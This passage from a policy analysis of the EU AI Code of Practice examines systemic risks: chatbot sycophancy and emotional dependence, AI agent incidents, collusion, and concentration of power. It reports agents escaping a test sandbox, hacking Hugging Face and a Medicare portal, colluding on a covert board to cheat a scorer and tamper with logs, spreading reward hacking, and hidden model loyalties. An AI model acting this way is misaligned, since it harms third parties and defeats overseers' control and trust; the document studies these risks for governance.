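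| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Deaths are permanent; a company can withdraw an update quickly, but nobody knows how long dependence lasts |
| Asymmetric impact | One company's training decision can affect hundreds of millions of people |

Reversing the harm could also cause distress. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at ending conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A provider that abruptly made its chatbot colder might therefore hurt the people who depended on it most.

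### Can reach alone make a risk systemic?

With a million weekly users, a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 people, and a few public clinics could perhaps look after them. With 800 million weekly users, it means 1.2 million people. Each user faces the same risk in both cases, but only the second is plausibly a problem for society as a whole.

A chatbot's reach also means that many people are exposed to the same error at the same time. A therapist who agrees too readily with patients affects a few dozen people, and other therapists have different habits. An update that makes a chatbot sycophantic affects all its users at once, including those who go to it for a second opinion. Financial regulators worry for a similar reason when banks all hold the same assets.

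The main objection is that any product with enough users will have many who are suicidal, whether or not it harms them. A weather app with 800 million users would also have more than a million suicidal users, and nobody would call it a systemic risk. The risk should be measured by multiplying the number of users by the harm the product causes each of them. The trials therefore matter more than OpenAI's more striking totals.

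In law, however, a risk with wide reach must still pass the specificity test. A provider could accept that its chatbot harms a million people and still conclude that the risk is not systemic, because an older model with as many users would cause the same harm. That conclusion is hard to defend for this kind of harm, because making the popular chatbot safer would probably prevent much of it.

### Would it fit under harmful manipulation?

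A provider could avoid the specificity test by treating the risk as part of harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks. Some of the wording fits well, since Samwald and colleagues describe manipulation that people cannot reasonably detect and that works through personalised targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions". A chatbot designed to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving could qualify.

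Most cases of mental health harm and emotional dependence fit poorly under harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code names, because the Code defines it as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. Sycophancy usually arises because training rewards answers that people like, and its effect on users may be unplanned. In cases of psychosis, the user often already has the delusion and the chatbot agrees with it. People can also become dependent on a chatbot even when they know exactly what it is.

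Classifying emotional dependence as harmful manipulation would change what the provider looks for. Tests for manipulation measure whether a model can change someone's mind, whereas tests for dependence would need to track users' sleep, loneliness and time with other people over months. A model could be poor at persuasion and still be such good company that users come to depend on it.

Mental health harm could be overlooked if it is treated as a form of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it follows the Code, describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so mental health would be a small part of the category. It is also the least developed category. OpenAI calls its approach to the risk "exploratory", has not yet set out detailed tiers for it, and thinks monitoring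 after release may work better than testing before it.

### What changes if the risk is systemic

OpenAI's framework lists only the four risks that the Code specifies. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in "a single incident". The definition also covers other severe harms, but this example would not include suicides that followed separate conversations, even if there were more than 50. OpenAI may still have considered mental health in its confidential Model Reports.

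OpenAI handles the problem as ordinary product safety. It said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians helped, and pairs of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. This is a serious effort, so treating the problem as a systemic risk under the Code would mainly change who can check the work and whether OpenAI is free to stop it.

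| | Ordinary product safety | Further systemic risk under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company chooses the tests | Tests must be state of the art, and independent evaluators must normally run some |
| Release | The company applies its own policy | The company must first show that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Reporting | The company decides what to publish | The AI Office receives the analysis in the Model Report |
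| After release | The company can change or drop its monitoring | The company must monitor the risk and reassess it when circumstances change |

The Code's rules on evaluators would help in testing for these harms. Testing teams need expertise in the risk they assess, so a provider would have to involve people who understand mental illness. The teams would also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would be enough for simulated conversations but not for studying dependence that develops over a year.

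Some duties apply however the provider classifies these harms. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act also requires OpenAI to assess effects on mental well-being, although it is unclear how far that duty covers ordinary chats.

The Commission has also proposed a more direct rule, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, which would cover both companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to avoid designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" and assess the risks before deployment. The proposal has no specificity test, so a small company with an old model would face the same basic duty as OpenAI.

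By default, chatbots could not use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. This may help less than expected, because access to past chats had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though the participants were adults. Roeingh also points out that the proposal does not expressly cover how companies train their models, which is where sycophancy often begins.

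The proposal's protection is also limited by age. In Bergson and colleagues' study, the patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use had a median age of 27.5, so most of them would have been too old to be covered.

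## Misbehaving agents and interactions between agents

Emotional dependence fits badly under harmful manipulation, because tests for manipulation would mostly miss it. A similar question of classification arose in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents might show a new kind of systemic risk or belong under the four risks the Code already names.

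*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. For example, a chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can book it.

Agents can also behave differently in different places. Anthropic had an agent run a vending machine in its own offices, where an improved version did much better than the first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

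### When does a new event need a new category?

The first event of its kind may still fall under a risk the Code already names. The Code has no rule for deciding when it does, but a provider could ask whether a proper assessment of the named risk would have looked for this kind of failure, and whether the same safeguards would help to prevent it. If both answers are yes, a separate category adds little. Otherwise, the provider should add the failure to its list of candidate risks.

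### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the test answers.

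Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably involved.

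In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to unexpected communication between agents, but they let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing.

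### The breach of the Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the second incident from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, OpenAI was using an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health body, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

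The two disclosures went very differently:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI links the breach to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI's role becomes public | 21 July, through OpenAI | By 24 September, through the Australian government |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, and about a month of that came after its security team had documented it. Australia's prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

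Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't find out until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

### What the EU was told

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

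OpenAI published that post a day after linking the attack to its agents, so speed was not the main problem. The post mentions contact with Hugging Face, with the vendor of the flawed software, and with the owners of other affected services, but not with any EU authority.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office. The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model is on the market, and the research prototype did most of the hacking. Constantin (2026) raises the same doubt in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

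That argument does not cover the whole incident, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also executed code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI had changed the model's safeguards for the test, but it was selling the same model to customers.

Another case exposed a different gap, in the deadlines for reporting incidents. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the EU, but The Next Web found no obvious deadline for reporting such a case, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

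*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July incident shows a need for better information-sharing rules.

Late disclosure also makes it harder to find new risks. The Code requires providers to take competitors' incidents into account, but they can do so only if they know about them. For about three months, other providers had no public account of the Medicare breach.

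### Both incidents fit the named risks

The attack on Hugging Face fits under cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The Code describes this risk as a model "enabling" attacks, which suggests a human attacker, but nobody had asked for this attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The incident also fits under loss of control, which does not require anyone to intend harm.

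The Medicare breach is a weaker example of cyber offence, since it involved one agent and one portal. It fits better under loss of control, because the agent broke in after OpenAI asked it to do research.

OpenAI could probably have switched the agent off if it had noticed the breach in time, but the Code's definition also covers losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Even a fairly minor breach like this one can be evidence of a serious risk.

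The answer to both practical questions is yes for each incident. A good assessment of loss of control would test what an agent does when it cannot complete its task by permitted means. The usual safeguards would also help. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

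A new category is therefore unnecessary. Using the existing ones also has the big advantage that the provider's duty to assess the risk applies at once. The provider cannot argue that hacking by agents fails the specificity test, as xAI could have argued about sexualised images.

### What the named risks can hide

The disadvantage is that a provider may examine only the parts of an event that match the category. An ordinary assessment of cyber offence could miss at least two features of the July incident.

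The danger in this incident came from the safety test itself. The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing its models with few safeguards, as the Code generally requires. A provider that treated the incident only as evidence of hacking ability might run more hacking tests, which would give agents more chances to escape unless the provider also isolated them better.

The agents also worked together. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. Testing one agent at a time would measure how well it hacks and follows instructions, but not what hundreds of agents might do if they could share their discoveries.

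OpenAI examined this cooperation in its technical report. But another provider could assess both cyber offence and loss of control without putting two agents in the same test. A better approach would be to assess the incident under the named risks straight away, then consider whether any feature the usual tests leave out poses a further risk.

### How the agents cooperated

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

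Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

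The agents had created this message board themselves, in a shared service meant for installing software. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this training to unofficial channels. Difficult tasks made the problem worse. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of those discussed on the board.

cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that after the board was removed, a model still in use, which had been trained on the agents' messages, rebuilt the same structure within two days.

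The investigation is good evidence that agents can collude without anyone telling them to. It cannot show how much contact with each other changed their behaviour, because there was no comparable group of agents working alone.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made this comparison in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, including a faulty one that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

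In most of the team experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled each one as accepted or rejected. What they saw made a huge difference:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contains only honest work | 4% |
| The record contains a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The record contains a cheat after review by an AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

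The AI reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A provider that judged this safeguard only by how often the reviewer caught cheating would have missed this effect.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

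In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents cheated after three rounds.

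Agents that had seen a cheat that was accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record). But the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. The evidence is strong, because the same model behaved very differently depending on what it saw. It is less clear how often such cheating would spread in real workplaces, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

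### Is this specific to advanced models?

If a provider treated the spread of cheating as a further risk, that risk would have to pass the specificity test. Vaid's results do not suggest that cheating spreads more easily among more advanced models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Whether a model copies cheats may depend more on which company made it than on how capable it is. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that training may partly explain this, but also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

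However, these rates measure how often agents cheat, not how much damage they do. GPT-4.1 might copy a bad piece of code, while a more advanced agent might copy a method of breaking into another company's servers. Contagious cheating combined with advanced hacking skills could therefore pass the specificity test, even if contagious cheating alone would not.

### Collusion as a source of risk

The Code's list of model propensities includes colluding with other AI models or systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. The Code treats these propensities as possible sources of systemic risk, not as risks in themselves.

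This makes some sense, because colluding agents could steal data, fix prices or hide a mistake from their supervisors, and each harm needs different safeguards. In herd selling, the source of the risk would be agents reacting in the same way, and the risk would be a market crash.

The weakness of this approach is that providers consider a source only if it is relevant to a risk they have listed. A provider that listed only the four specified risks might look for collusion in hacking but have no reason to look for it in pricing.

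Hacker and colleagues go further and include interactions between agents among the systemic risks that EU law overlooks. But a provider that started its search for risks from the Code's list of risk sources could identify these interactions under the existing rules.

### Can one provider find a failure that involves several?

OpenAI trained the models involved in the July incident, ran the agents and controlled the test environment. Even so, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognise the importance of the message board. When agents from several companies work together, each provider has much less information than OpenAI had.

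Suppose 16 agents share a record of their work, and each has a 7% chance of cheating by itself, as in Vaid's experiment. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. The others would then see the cheating and might copy it.

Suppose that four providers each supply four of the agents. A provider that tests only its own four would see at least one of them cheat in about 25% of trials (1 − 0.93^4). A provider whose agents never cheat on their own would see no cheating, although its agents might copy a competitor's agent that cheats. Each provider could reasonably conclude that its own model was fairly safe and still miss most of the danger to the whole team.

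Providers could reduce this problem by including competitors' models in their tests. Vaid, an academic researcher, tested models from more than one company, so a large provider should be able to do the same. The provider could at least discover that a harmful interaction is possible, which would be enough to put the risk on its list.

The likelihood of harm would be much harder to estimate, because it depends on which models customers combine, what information the agents share and what they have permission to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, the companies that build systems and those that use them.

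Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is so fragmented that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. Their argument fits a failure involving several providers well, because if each model behaves acceptably in its own provider's tests, it is hard to say which provider should have prevented the harm. It does not explain the two OpenAI incidents, since one company was in charge throughout.

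They also criticise rules built around individual models or systems, because agents can create risks that appear only in real use. The Code has the same weakness, because a provider can take competitors' agents into account but cannot make those competitors share their test results or change their models.

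## Concentration of power and other diffuse harms

When agents from several companies cause a failure together, each provider sees only its own part. The problem is worse for diffuse harms, which build up over years from many models, users and institutions. The Code's named examples include "concentration of power", which can be such a harm. A provider has to consider it, but only as a risk from its own model.

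Whether this can work depends on what the phrase means, and the Code does not define it. It could mean at least three things:

- **Seizure of power:** a small group uses AI to take over a government, or to stay in office illegally.
- **Company dominance:** a few companies become so important that their customers, and even governments, cannot do without them.
- **Gradual loss of influence:** people have less and less say because companies, governments and other institutions rely on AI instead of on them.

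A provider can test whether its model would help with a coup. It can also measure how much its customers depend on it, although it has an interest in understating the result. People's gradual loss of influence is much harder to assess, because it could happen even if every model did exactly what its users wanted.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ways people influence the economy, culture and the state. Some are deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company. Others are so ordinary that hardly anyone notices them. A government has to care about its citizens' health and education partly because it depends on their taxes, and companies need customers with wages to spend. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century.

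If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would need people less. A state that got most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Managers who wanted to keep people in charge would lose business to faster and cheaper competitors that let AI make the decisions.

In the milder version of this future, people could become richer while losing their say in how the economy works, and ordinary economic measures such as growth would look excellent. In the more extreme version, people would struggle to pay for land, energy and other basic resources because AI systems had outcompeted them.

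*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related danger, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative", in contrast to the single "decisive" event that most writing on AI catastrophes describes, such as a superintelligent system taking over. For example, years of fake news, job losses and data leaks might leave a country unable to cope with a cyber attack that it would once have survived. A provider that assessed the attack in isolation would underestimate the damage.

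Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts describe feedback that makes the danger grow but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests or political movements against AI. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to the prospect of them.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which society drifts in one direction for decades, but a weaker reason to leave the risk off a provider's list. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it may fail because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People also need to know what is happening before they can resist it.

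The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes early signs of smaller effects: relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking and make them trust AI too readily. Its chapter on systemic risks covers human autonomy and the labour market, while weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and loss of control come under misuse and malfunctions. By contrast, the Code, which Bengio also helped to draft, treats only those four as systemic from the start.

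### Why testing one model can miss the harm

People usually divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where the system goes wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe add "structural" risks, in which a technology changes the situation everyone has to act in. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

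Suppose every accountancy firm replaces its trainees with AI. Twenty years later, nobody has enough experience to check the AI's work, although nobody misused it and it never malfunctioned.

Model tests are much better suited to misuse and accidents than to diffuse harms. A tester can ask a model for help with a weapon and see how it responds, but can't find out by questioning the model whether a profession can still work without it.

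The four specified risks do not cover this gap. Even loss of control would not apply if people gradually lost influence while every model still obeyed its users.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. The last column below shows how each level applies to the position of a model's provider.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example | What the provider can see |
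|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model and share its faults | The same bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation | Most of the problem |
| Several models | Different models fail in similar ways | Banks' models all react to a shock by selling | Its own model's behaviour |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok's sexualised images on X | A lot if one company runs both, otherwise little |
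| Model and institution | A model becomes part of how an institution makes decisions | Predictive policing keeps sending officers to the same districts because of biased records | Little without the institution's help |

The Code works best for risks from a single model. A company's dominance can be such a risk, but a gradual loss of influence involves many models and the institutions that use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many AI agents. It concludes that much of managing this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and ensures that people can still meet their needs.

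### An invented example: five providers and one harm

Suppose public authorities in the EU decide millions of applications for benefits and permits every year. Models from five providers make 60% of the decisions, 12% each, and officials make the rest. Applicants can appeal to an official, but appeals work only while enough officials still know how to decide a case. Assume appeals stop working once AI makes more than half of the decisions.

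Each provider sees that its own 12% is far below 50% and concludes that its model has no significant effect on appeals. Together, the five models have stopped appeals from working, and each provider has contributed a fifth of that harm, but none of the five assessments mentions it.

A provider could try to do better by asking what would happen without its model. The answer depends on who would take over the work:

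| Method | AI's share of decisions | What the provider would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Count only its own decisions | 12% | Its contribution is insignificant |
| Remove its model and let officials take over | 48% | Its contribution is decisive, because appeals would work again |
| Remove its model and let competitors take over | 60% | Its contribution is zero, because nothing would change |

The provider could defend any of these answers. The last may be the most realistic in a competitive market, and it is also the most convenient. But if all five providers gave it, they would conclude that nobody had contributed to a harm that plainly exists.

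Letting officials take over does not always solve the problem either. If appeals stopped working when AI made 40% of decisions instead of 50%, removing one provider would still leave AI with 48%, and every provider could again say that its own model made no difference.

EU competition law has dealt with a similar problem. The 1991 *Delimitis* case concerned contracts that tied German pubs to a particular brewery. One such contract hardly affects the beer market, but thousands can keep new breweries out. The Court of Justice held that judges should first examine the combined effect of all similar contracts, then ask whether the brewery's own contracts contribute significantly to it.

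The Commission's 2014 notice on minor agreements gives rough thresholds. Such contracts are unlikely to have a combined effect if they cover less than 30% of the market, and a supplier with a market share of 5% or less generally does not contribute significantly to that effect. In the invented example, AI makes 60% of the decisions and each of the five providers accounts for 12%, so all five would count as significant contributors.

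Those percentages concern access to a market and would not transfer directly to AI, but the order of the questions would. A provider should first ask whether the total harm is significant, and only then whether its own model contributes materially to it. The AI Act's definition allows this because it refers to "models" in the plural. This would be hard to apply in practice because each provider knows its own contribution (the 12%) but not those of the others (the 48%).

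### How the Code adds up harm

The Code adds up some harm across versions of one company's model, but has no similar rule for harm across competitors' models. Its glossary generally treats "model" as covering all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used, so a provider cannot make a risk disappear by dividing it among several versions.

Incident reporting has a comparable gap. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of the AI Act with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. That comparison found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each below the reporting threshold. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in their own survey of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. Under rules like these, 100,000 failed appeals might not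 count as a serious incident, because a single failed appeal would hardly count as one.

Harm that grows in small steps can also go unnoticed. Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one that it has already assessed, and then give outside evaluators less access. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This saves pointless work in most cases. But if ten updates each led authorities to hand over another 2% of their decisions to AI, each update might look immaterial even though AI's share would have risen by 20 percentage points.

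### What a provider can test for a coup

The case for assessing individual models is much stronger for seizures of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but advanced AI could replace many of them.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. A leader could staff an army or government with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them, and even its other users would not know. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models for itself.

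Open loyalty is the easiest kind to test. Evaluators could ask a model to plan the arrest of judges who had ruled against the government, and vary who gives the order. If the model refused an opposition leader but helped a president, or the provider's own chief executive, it would have a dangerous preference. The test should also include lawful requests, such as planning security for an election, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass despite being of little use.

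The Code would help evaluators interpret the results. Providers have to explain in a Model Report which principles they want the model to follow and how it should prioritise different instructions. Evaluators can compare this with the model's behaviour. The Code also lists "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, among its possible sources of systemic risk.

A hidden loyalty is harder to find because the model may behave normally almost all the time. Suppose the loyalty shows in one request out of 10,000. A thousand random tests would have about a 10% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9999^1,000), and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 tests. If the loyalty appeared only after a secret password, random testing would almost certainly fail. The provider would also have to check the training data for tampering, as the Code suggests, and keep records of who changed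 the model.

A provider knows who has access to its model, but the model's answers do not reveal whether that access is exclusive. The Model Report must describe how the model has been used and how the provider expects people to use it, including for developing or overseeing other models.

None of these tests can rule out a coup, since people who control a model can retrain it after it passes. They can still reveal a serious danger in one model without information from competitors. The specified risks would cover only part of the danger of a coup. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation could both play a role, but a model that secretly obeys its maker does not fit easily under loss of control, because its maker still controls it.

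### Using reach, effects and outside opinion

The Code does not limit providers to laboratory tests, so they can also learn something about the slower harms. Samwald and colleagues list the number of business and end users, and the vulnerability of the social environment the model may affect, as possible sources of risk. Model evaluations can cover a model's effects as well as its capabilities.

The Code's suggested research methods, such as forecasting and public consultation, are also broad enough for this. In the invented example, a provider could:

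- count the authorities that use its model
- ask officials how often they change the model's decisions
- ask applicants whether they managed to reach a person
- forecast how many more authorities will adopt AI

If a provider's share of decisions had risen from 4% to 12% in two years, the Code's precautionary principle would also call for the provider to consider further growth. Jedlička's criticism is useful here because a simple projection would leave out a public backlash or a change in the law, so the provider would do better to consider several scenarios.

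This research would probably not give the provider a reliable estimate of the total harm, but it might be enough to put the risk on the list of candidates.

### Where the characteristics fit

The Code's characteristics of systemic risk suit a seizure of power far better than a gradual loss of influence:

| Characteristic | Seizure of power | Company dominance | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
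| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably, if only the best models can replace soldiers and officials | Unclear, because price and distribution matter too | Doubtful once cheap models can replace people |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes | Yes, even if only economic effects count | Yes, if it happens on a large scale |
| Spread across the value chain | Possible, for instance through a hidden loyalty in every product that uses the model | Yes | Yes |
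| Capability-dependent | Strongly | Partly | Partly |
| Reach-dependent | Partly | Strongly | Strongly |
| High velocity | Yes, a coup can take days | Usually not | No, at least at first sight |
| Compounding or cascading | Yes | Possibly | Yes, since lost economic power can lead to lost political power |
| Difficult to reverse | Yes | Often, if customers cannot easily switch | Possibly permanent |
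| Asymmetric impact | Yes, a few people can take over a country | Partly, since a few companies affect everyone | No, since it results from millions of separate decisions |

A coup by a small group differs from a gradual loss of influence most in speed and asymmetry. The coup could happen before anyone had time to respond, while a gradual loss has no obvious culprit and gives society years to notice.

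It is fair to treat a slow harm as less urgent only if people can repair the damage once they notice it. The Code describes a high-velocity risk as one "potentially outpacing mitigations", so velocity depends on how quickly people can respond. If authorities lost their experienced officials over five years and needed ten to train new ones, the harm would outpace the remedy, and a provider could reasonably argue that even this slow change has high velocity.

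Asymmetry has no such solution, but it is only a contributing characteristic, so lacking it does not disqualify the risk.

The specificity test is a more serious obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without any single great advance in AI, which seems to count against this risk passing the test. However, their argument also depends on AI becoming better than people at most kinds of work, and older models were not good enough for that. The most advanced models might therefore pose a significantly greater risk when institutions first start replacing people with them.

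Once cheaper models caught up, the risk would no longer meet the test, just as it became harder to reverse. A provider would therefore have the strongest legal reason to identify the risk early, when there is the least evidence for it.

### Can a company assess its own dominance?

Few providers will volunteer to identify their own dominance as a systemic risk, because they would have to describe their commercial success as a danger to society. If a provider then found the risk unacceptable, the Code would require it to act, perhaps by restricting sales of the model. A written admission might also interest competition authorities.

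The Code has some protection against conflicts of interest. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, explains the rules on responsibility within a company. A provider must assign four roles:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance

The provider must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, under the oversight of its management bodies. This arrangement can stop a sales team from approving its own product. It is much less useful when the whole company benefits from the risk, because senior managers then also have an interest in taking it.

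The Code's security rules go slightly further by counting senior managers among the possible "insider threats", so a provider should consider that its own executives might try to misuse a model. But these rules mainly cover theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A chief executive who orders staff to train a loyal model may have full authority over that work, so the usual access controls would not stop it.

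Outside evaluators would be better at looking for a hidden loyalty in a model than the staff of a provider suspected of planting one. The Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. But they cannot discover market power by testing a model.

Safety measures can themselves concentrate power. The Code suggests limiting access to vetted users and not releasing a model's parameters at first. These measures make it harder for criminals to misuse a model but also leave the strongest capabilities with a few companies and the customers they choose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about this kind of exclusive access.

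The Code requires the overall systemic risk from a model to be acceptable, so a provider should count this side effect when it decides who gets access. But a company that profits from exclusivity is a poor judge of how much exclusivity is necessary. It would be more sensible for the provider to supply the facts, such as how long its main customers would need to switch to another model, and for someone else to decide whether there is a systemic risk.

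### Shared assessment

Providers could solve part of the problem by pooling information. The Code recognises the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and lets providers use joint forecasts. In the invented example, each company could tell an independent body how many decisions its model makes, and the body could publish the total of 60% without revealing any company's customers. This would be legally safer than direct contact between the companies, since EU law restricts the exchange of sensitive commercial information between competitors.

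Such a scheme would have to be nearly complete. If one of the five refused to take part, the published total would be 48%, just under the point where appeals stop working, and readers would wrongly conclude that appeals still worked. The total would also miss models that authorities had downloaded and run themselves.

Hacker and colleagues recommend a related approach, "reciprocal risk analysis", for models inside platforms. The platform would consider how AI changes its existing risks, the model's provider would take the platform into account in its own assessment, and both would look for new risks that arise only from the combination. The same approach could work for institutions. For example, a benefits authority knows how many experienced officials it has left, while the provider knows what kinds of errors its model makes.

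### Monitoring society directly

A public body could also measure the harm itself, as financial authorities do when they monitor the whole financial system. In the example, it would count how many decisions AI makes and check whether appeals still work, without first dividing the harm among five companies.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure:

| Area | Possible measures |
|---|---|
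| Economy | AI's share of the economy; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
| Politics | The complexity of laws; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces |

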